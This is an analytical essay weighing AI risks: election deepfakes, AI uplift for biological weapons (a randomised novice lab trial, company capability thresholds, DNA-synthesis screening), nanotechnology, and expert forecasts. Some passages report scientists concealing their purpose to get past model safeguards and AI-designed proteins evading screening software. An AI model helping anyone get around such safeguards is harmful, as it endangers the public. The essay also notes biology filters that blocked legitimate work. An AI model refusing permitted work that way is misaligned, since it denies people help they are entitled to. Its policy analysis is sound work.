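In a survey of 1,000 American adults, four out of five had some worry about AI and misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* found that these worries were linked to watching the news, especially on television, and not to experience with AI tools.

Fears about AI in the 2024 elections were mostly wrong. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of its cases, drawn from around the world, had no deceptive purpose. Campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for example. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta has reasons to report a low number, and fact-checkers would miss a swarm that posted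 only opinions. But nobody has shown that AI content decided any national election in 2024.

It is hard to show that it didn't, either. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that good policy is very difficult without measurements of what generative AI has changed. Counting fakes is not enough, because the count doesn't show how many people they reached.

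A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. A month earlier in Moldova, a BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid people to post propaganda and told them to use ChatGPT to write it. The governing pro-European party kept its majority. Both winners might have done better without the fakes, but any effect was too small to change who won.

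*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 experts, who gave political deepfake videos an average threat rating of 6.31 out of 7. When asked for the most urgent risk, 78% chose deepfake videos that interfere with elections. They agreed much less about what to do. 30% chose government regulation as the most effective response, more than chose any other, but 15% thought it the least effective.

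They may be focusing on the wrong kind of fake. A candidate can deny the specific claim in a deepfake within hours, as Connolly did, but the campaign in Romania made hardly any claims that a fact-checker could have refuted. It made a little-known man look popular, and he had won the first round by the time officials explained this to the public.

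## How hard new biological and nanotechnological weapons are to make

Making a biological weapon requires people who can do delicate work with living material, often for months, whereas AI can supply most of the accounts and posts for a fake crowd in an afternoon. Pathogens are a fairer test of the LessWrong reader's claim than nanotechnology, because very dangerous ones already exist in nature, and several states turned some of them into weapons during the twentieth century.

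### From intention to mass harm

An attack requires someone who wants to kill a great many people. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy". The few would-be terrorists rarely have the training and resources for a biological attack. They would have to choose a plan, get materials and somewhere to work, make the agent, keep it effective until they used it, and spread it without anyone noticing any of these steps.

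An attack fails if any stage fails, so the chances of getting through each stage multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a determined group has a 30% chance at each of five stages. Its overall chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. An adviser who made two of the stages certain would raise that to 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is about eleven times higher but still means failure 97% of the time. People who stress how hard these weapons are to make and people who stress how much AI could add may therefore both be right. Real stages are not independent, since a well-run group will do well at several of them, and a group that fails can sometimes try again.

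The stages also differ more in importance than the example suggests. If an agent is contagious, the number of deaths no longer depends on how much of it the attacker can make, which is why the highest death estimates are for pandemics.

Much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this knowledge belongs to teams as much as to individuals, and that bad management destroys it. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and had full records of its earlier work, but it still had to bring in experienced staff from other sites when it moved production to a new plant.

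Critics think this argument lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak rank these skills by difficulty in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks alone, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They conclude that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier, but a lack of laboratory experience is only a weak one. If they are right, AI matters here mainly if it can supply that judgement.

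### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader prophesied the end of the world, tried harder than any other known terrorist group to make biological weapons. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings, and members with scientific degrees. It attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, but none is known to have killed anyone.

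For *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group and found both technical and human failures. The head of the biological programme had graduate training but was working outside his field. One strain the group released was a harmless one used in vaccines. The leaders valued loyalty over competence, kept the work secret even from members who could have helped, and moved on to new projects before the old ones worked.

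The group did better with chemical weapons, which Danzig and colleagues judge were easier for it. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had made the agent hurriedly because it expected a police raid, and the agent was impure. This was the group's most successful attack, but it was far smaller than its leader had hoped.

A good chatbot might have corrected some of the group's factual mistakes. It would also have let a few trusted members ask questions without involving anyone else, so secrecy would have hindered the work less. It would have helped much less with a leader who promoted flatterers. But this was a single group 30 years ago, and equipment has since become cheaper and written guidance far easier to find. The group's failure is good evidence that money and determination are not enough, but weak evidence about what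 a more competent group could do now.

Expertise and access make a biological attack easier. In 2001 someone posted letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who already had the skill, material and workplace that Aum had tried to buy.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Most participants were undergraduates. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the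 summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific instruction.

The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

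The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, and both the forecasters and the researchers had expected far more successes. The number of people who succeeded differed by only one between the groups. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task either, though AI users did better on four of the five and succeeded about six days sooner on the easiest core task.

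AI users also got further before they failed. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is a small gain in an eight-week trial, but it would matter more to someone who had a year.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not succeed more often.

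### Why the trial leaves the question open

There were only nine successes in all, so chance could easily hide a real effect. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

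The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that the effect was positive at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

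There was no sign that the factor of 1.42 compounded across tasks. In the same model, the estimated improvement for the whole core sequence was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the factor of 1.42 had applied separately to each of three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would have risen by 1.42³, or nearly three times. At the top of the interval around 1.42, it would have risen eighteenfold. One likely reason the improvement didn't compound is that AI gave bad advice on the hardest task.

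The trial is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase per task, for these novices using these models. It neither rules out a doubling nor shows that there was any effect. It also left out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. In other ways it was harder than a real attempt, because participants could work for only four hours a day and could not ask a friend for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped to fund the trial but had no control over its design.

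A more serious limitation is that most of the models were released in the first half of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. As of early November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The nearest substitute is a reanalysis by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of the old trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared the participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks.

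They looked at one core task, which began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 began the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. Bad advice, as well as poor technique, had stopped many of the others.

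Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of successes. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, as 12 of the 29 did, there would have been about 25 successes. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice are likely to have been more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. That is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the trial is still needed, because a model that answers correctly in a test may still confuse a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

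Tests on computers already show a much larger effect. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and on some tests outperformed experts. One of these tests, designed by SecureBio, covers practical problems in virology. Experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, so the novices seem to have lowered the AI's score.

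In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg's group, nine minutes with a chatbot moved people's opinions by 9 points. Eight weeks with several chatbots made no clear difference to whether a beginner could finish the work in a laboratory. The outcomes are not comparable in size or importance, but the results support the LessWrong reader's view if we compare only how easily AI produces any measurable effect.

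### How the companies rate their own models

AI companies have become more worried about known weapons than the trial alone would justify. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team needs to develop a new one.

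In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. It reached the same judgements about Claude Opus 5 in July and, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, about that model in late September. "Treats as" means that Anthropic can't confidently rule out that the model passes the threshold, so as a precaution it applies the safeguards it would need if the model did.

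OpenAI takes a similar approach. In July 2025 it gave ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself, a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. The rating stands for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI said in the system card that there was no definitive evidence ChatGPT agent could do this. It gave GPT-5 and several later models the same rating. Because these ratings reflect what the companies can't rule out, they don't measure how many more people could make a weapon.

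Anthropic relies mainly on human experts to judge how much its models could help someone make new weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

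The specialists said the model was good at reading the literature and planning, but poor at coming up with new ideas. It was overconfident, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge its errors got them corrected, while others carried them forward. This is a serious handicap for a novice, and it also appeared in the laboratory trial.

However, one exercise suggests that AI can already replace a good part of the specialist knowledge that CB-2 is about. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked them to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Only some teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams they were. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was defensive, took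 place on paper and involved only five teams.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A 2026 revision, which Anthropic calls a clarification, replaced this with the test of substituting for world-leading specialists. In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card of June 2026, Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is much closer to the old wording than to the new one.

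### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic has an interest in finding that its models don't cross CB-2, since a model that did would need stricter controls and be harder to sell. But it may also gain some attention from saying that its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Outside checks would help, but few exist.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. It mainly criticizes the conclusion for relying on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test gave the model too little computing time to show what it could do. They call it highly concerning that no third party was asked to check the biological findings, although outsiders had examined a version of the model for other dangers. The reviewers saw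 only published evidence, so their agreement adds less than a real audit would.

SecureBio reports in its statement of principles that it has audited several models for biological risk before release, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it complains that access varies from company to company, that the companies often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings.

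According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one had volunteered details of a possible attack and that he found its cunning chilling. The companies replied that the answers contained only public information and did not enable real harm. Experts who tested the chatbots said an attack would still take considerable expertise. Relman can judge far better than most people whether an answer is dangerous, but he can't tell from reading it whether a beginner could follow it.

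Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated 18 models from several countries as green, yellow or red on a range of dangers, including manipulation and biological misuse. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red for suspending development or use. No model was red for any danger. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation because they clearly influenced people. For biological and chemical risk, the researchers could not rule out yellow for most models. This fits the view that AI became capable of manipulation first. But a yellow rating doesn't represent the same amount of harm for both dangers, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

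### Help for experts

Most of the public debate is about novices, because there are so many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that renting a powerful AI would give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. Experts are far fewer, but each needs much less help. A chatbot that saves a trained scientist a few months may do more for a real weapons programme than one that helps a beginner improve but still leaves them unskilled.

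The first detailed reports of attempted misuse involve experts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The scientists had hidden the purpose of their work to get past the safeguards, and in one case there were signs that the research was for a military institution. Anthropic could not always tell whether a project was for a weapon or a vaccine, so the number of weapons projects is unknown and could be zero. The company also said that its older models could not have helped a skilled user much, and the biological cases did not involve its newest ones.

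New pathogens are harder to make than known ones, even for experts, because there is no proven method and a design may not work. An attacker might spend years on something less dangerous than what already exists. New pathogens are still a concern because existing vaccines, tests and immunity might not work against them.

AI can now design some simple viruses. In a preprint of September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute described complete genomes that their AI models had generated for viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the team tried about 300 designs and 16 worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors hope to use others like them against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The scientists started from a very small and well-studied natural virus, left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and relied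 on a skilled laboratory to find the few designs that worked. Viruses that infect people are much more complicated, and making one spread among them is a different problem from making one that kills bacteria in a dish. But anyone can download one of the models, and Forkast reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University warned in the journal *Science* of urgent questions about safety.

Specialised models of this kind are hard to use, so mostly experts have used them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers general AI agents that can plan a project and operate the specialised software themselves. Such an agent might do for the user what neither a chatbot nor the specialised tool could do alone. This would narrow the gap between novices and experts, at least for work done on a computer.

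### Screening DNA orders and other safeguards

AI helps fraudsters least with moving the money, a stage that banks can monitor. The nearest equivalent in biology is buying materials. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers use synthesis screening, which means they compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whether or not the customer used AI, and it doesn't depend on what any AI company does.

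Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on common rules in 2009, says they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. Suppliers outside the group can choose not to screen, which saves them a cost that responsible competitors bear. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. This rule doesn't cover private buyers, whom an attacker would most resemble. President Trump ordered a revision of the rules in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline.

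The lists have a weakness too, because they are based on known dangers. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could get past the screening software. They told the suppliers in confidence before publishing, and an update raised the detection rate to about 97% for the variants most likely to work. The team tested the variants only on computers and never made them. Defenders adapted in time, which is encouraging, but this depended on well-meaning people finding the problem first.

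AI companies also use software to block dangerous biological questions, but a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company's blocks stopped so much legitimate work that it cut them by about 85% in August 2026. Anthropic still bars research in areas such as virology that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Users can sometimes trick a model into answering anyway, and these blocks are useless for models that people download and run themselves.

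RAND therefore recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The chances of getting past each layer multiply, just as the chances of completing each stage do. If three independent layers each stop 70% of attempts, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, get through. A layer adds much less protection if it fails for the same reason as another.

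The right defences also depend on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that lists nine defences. According to the analysis, restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can make or buy what it needs, so it has to be deterred. Both approaches may fail against a small, capable group, such as a better-run Aum, if it is equipped well enough to get around the restrictions and is too fanatical to deter.

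Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production reduce the harm from any outbreak, natural or deliberate. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic asks governments to invest in this kind of resilience and to require companies to test their models. Britain has created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to speed up medical research so that defenders benefit from AI at least as fast as attackers do.

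### Nanotechnology

The danger from nanotechnology is far more speculative. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by positioning molecules precisely. Assemblers could also copy themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one assembler would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that such machines could escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

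Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers could never work. He said an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers of that kind. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they follow instructions to build proteins. Smalley replied in their published exchange of 2003 that ribosomes work in water and can make only the kinds of things biology makes. A machine that built hard materials in a vacuum would need a chemistry nobody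 had demonstrated.

Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. But that does not show that Drexler's machines would work. The US National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that useful molecular factories would not need to copy themselves freely, so grey goo was unlikely unless somebody built it deliberately.

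Scientists have made progress since then but are still a long way from building an assembler. They can push single atoms around on a surface, fold DNA into tiny boxes and moving arms, and make molecular machines that join a few building blocks in a set order. With AI, they can design proteins that don't exist in nature. All of this depends on large instruments or on chemicals that people supply. No one has publicly shown an artificial machine of this size that can gather raw materials and copy itself.

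The main reason to place nanotechnology well behind biology is that its weapons would be much harder to make. A group that wants a biological weapon can start from organisms that already copy themselves and cause disease, and states have already built such weapons. No one has yet invented Drexler's machines or most of the tools needed to make them. AI might speed up their invention and bring nanoweapons closer than Martin expected, but an AI that could do so would probably have transformed biology first.

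## What experts estimate for each risk

We can't predict how likely someone is to use a weapon in the next five years just from how hard it is to make, and there have been too few attacks to calculate a reliable rate. Researchers have therefore asked specialists and experienced forecasters for probabilities. The broadest of these studies covers 24 risks from AI, including fraud and false information. Two narrower studies cover only epidemics.

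### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This clears up misunderstandings while keeping senior experts from dominating the discussion. The panellists gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November.

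For each risk, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), by how likely they thought each was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. In the main scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are, with no extra precautions against AI.

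| Category | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) |
| Fraud and scams | at most 3.44 | more than 5% |
| Disinformation and influence | at most 3.44 | more than 5% |
| Loss of consensus reality | at most 3.44 | more than 5% |

The last three categories are not among the five the panel rated most severe, which puts an upper limit on their average severity. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

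Weapons and false information have almost the same average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. The distributions below would produce both results. Only the catastrophic shares (rounded) and the averages come from the study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Level of harm | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | 5% | 3% |
| Minor (2) | 16% | 16% |
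| Substantial (3) | 25% | 28% |
| Severe (4) | 33% | 40% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 21% | 13% |
| Average | 3.49 | 3.44 |

Averaging the severity ratings gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor, even though a minor harm kills nobody and a catastrophic one can kill millions. The near-tie in average severity is therefore misleading for a comparison of catastrophes, and the chances of 21.0% and 12.8% matter more.

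The two intervals overlap, and they measure only how much the result depends on who took part, not whether the panel was right. The gap also narrows if companies and governments take sensible, affordable precautions. The panel's estimate then falls to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and to between 5% and 10% for false information.

### What the panel was rating

The weapons and cyberattacks category combines biological weapons with malware, autonomous drones, and chemical and nuclear weapons. A panellist could have estimated 21% while thinking only of malware, and one wrote that cyberattacks already cause damage above the catastrophic threshold. Nanotechnology has no category of its own.

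MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* spreads manipulation over several categories. It defines "false information" as errors that AI spreads inadvertently, and puts deliberate propaganda under disinformation. Its fraud category also includes cheating at school and fake sexual images. Persuasion and manipulation appear again under "dangerous capabilities", which the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, but that category also includes weapons development. Adding these percentages would not give a total for manipulation, because the categories overlap, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out.

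Panellists estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 71 in false information. People who spend their careers on a danger may be unusually worried about it, so part of the gap between 21.0% and 12.8% could come from differences between the two groups. On another question, everybody chose up to three of all 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, but disinformation (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) were close behind. This question measured concern rather than probability, so it doesn't overturn the estimates, but the results suggest that weapons have a smaller lead among experts as a whole.

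Whether fraud counts as a catastrophic risk depends almost entirely on the loss threshold. Saeri and colleagues first planned to count any loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. They raised the figure to $100 billion after a trial run with six experts, partly because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One panellist spread the new threshold over five years, which gives $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI scams already exceed it. The estimate of $19 billion to $53 billion a year for fraud involving AI mostly supports this, since only the bottom of that range is below $20 billion.

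Most of the panel can't have reasoned this way. If everyone had been certain that fraud would reach the top level, its average severity would have been 5, not 3.44 or less. A likely reason is that the scale gives a number for the top level of financial loss but also describes it as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so panellists would call AI fraud a catastrophe only if they went by the number rather than the words.

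Some panellists also seem to have counted harm in which AI plays only a small part. One listed the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from COVID-19 among the costs of people disagreeing about the facts. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes, not just AI. If they wouldn't, the panel may have been rating how dangerous the world is in general. We can't tell from the estimates, because nobody asked the experts how likely each catastrophe would be without AI.

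### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They first gave a baseline estimate of the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

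The right-hand column converts the experts' median forecasts to five years, assuming that the yearly risk stays the same.

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The safeguards nearly cancel the increase, but the 0.4% forecast assumes all of them together: keeping the leading models' weights private, protecting those models against users who try to trick them, and legally requiring DNA suppliers in major economies to check customers and orders. Today anyone can download capable models, and much DNA screening is voluntary.

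The test in the table is SecureBio's test of practical virology. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress by five years or more.

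The forecast's condition has been met, but the risk may be lower than the 1.5% a year it gave for that case. People who expected an AI to pass the test in the 2030s probably imagined one that was also much better at everything else. Since a weaker system passed, the test may be a poorer sign of danger than they assumed, and models from about the same time gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial. But AI has improved a great deal since o3, so this reason for doubting the 1.5% figure gets weaker with each new model.

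The forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent. An AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus ought to be more alarming than one that did well on a test, yet the median forecast for it was a quarter of a percentage point lower. That difference means little in a group of 46, but the closeness of the two forecasts suggests that many people were choosing a number that felt suitably worrying.

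Even so, these forecasts help to interpret the Delphi panel's 21%. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would very probably cost more than $100 billion, so it would count as a catastrophe in both studies. If the risk of one is about 7% over five years, epidemics explain only about a third of the 21%, and the rest must come from cyberattacks, other weapons, or greater pessimism on the panel. Biological weapons alone might then rank below false information, though this is uncertain because different people produced the two figures with different methods. The Delphi study's ranking does depend on grouping biology with cyberattacks.

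### When experts and superforecasters disagree

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts in the epidemic study. They had disagreed much more in a tournament the same institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute on the tournament's biology results, seven experts on biological risk put the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, while superforecasters put it at 0.012%, about 84 times lower.

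The two groups gave fairly similar answers to more specific questions about laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

Much of the argument in the tournament was about which past events to count. No terrorist group has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, so forecasters who counted only successful attacks started from a rate of zero. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases in which a group without such a weapon would have used one. Many forecasters doubted that attackers would choose a disease over bullets or bombs, which are easier to aim. Others replied that an attacker who wants to kill everybody might choose a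 weapon that kills indiscriminately.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the near future, and nobody knows how well they can forecast events as far off as 2100. The institute recruited some of its experts from organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most biologists. The two groups disagree most about extinction, but their forecasts for the next five years, which matter more here, are close. Both groups could still be wrong in the same direction, as they were about the virology test.

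### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the forecast into parts, which makes it easier to see where people might disagree. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation. His model covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who start an epidemic with a virus they have made. It leaves out states and diseases that don't spread from person to person. The calculation is a multiplication:

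people able to do it × share who try each year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

He compares a baseline with a future in which AI passes two thresholds. It raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and it produces attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. The laboratory trial showed no sign of a ten-point rise, but it was too small to rule one out.

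| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

AI makes eleven times as many people capable of an attack, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try. He puts the share who try each year at about 0.3 in a million for biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and at 0.06 in a million for science graduates with AI help. These rates are very hard to check, since hardly anyone has ever tried. If the rates were ten times lower, the risk of an epidemic would be too.

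The extra 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. At that value, a million deaths would cost $8.3 trillion, 83 times the financial threshold in the Delphi study. A risk that mainly causes financial losses could therefore qualify as catastrophic in that study with far less harm than one that mainly causes deaths.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimates had the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. A summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* on GovAI's website also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. The comparison below uses the full report's figures of 12,000 deaths and $100 billion because that report explains the assumptions behind them.

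These figures are probably too low for comparing expected losses. Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths, not 14,000. The numbers differ because Righetti ran many simulations with different assumptions and reports the median. His 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and a few enormous results pull the average far above the median. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median, which would raise the extra loss from $100 billion a year to roughly $400 billion.

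### Comparing fraud with epidemics

The next table shows how much AI might add to yearly losses from epidemics, counting each death as a loss of $8.3 million, for comparison with the $19 billion to $53 billion for fraud involving AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked only about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so the average number of deaths in the rows based on its forecasts is an assumption.

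| Source and scenario | Extra yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Righetti, middle of the simulations | $100 billion |
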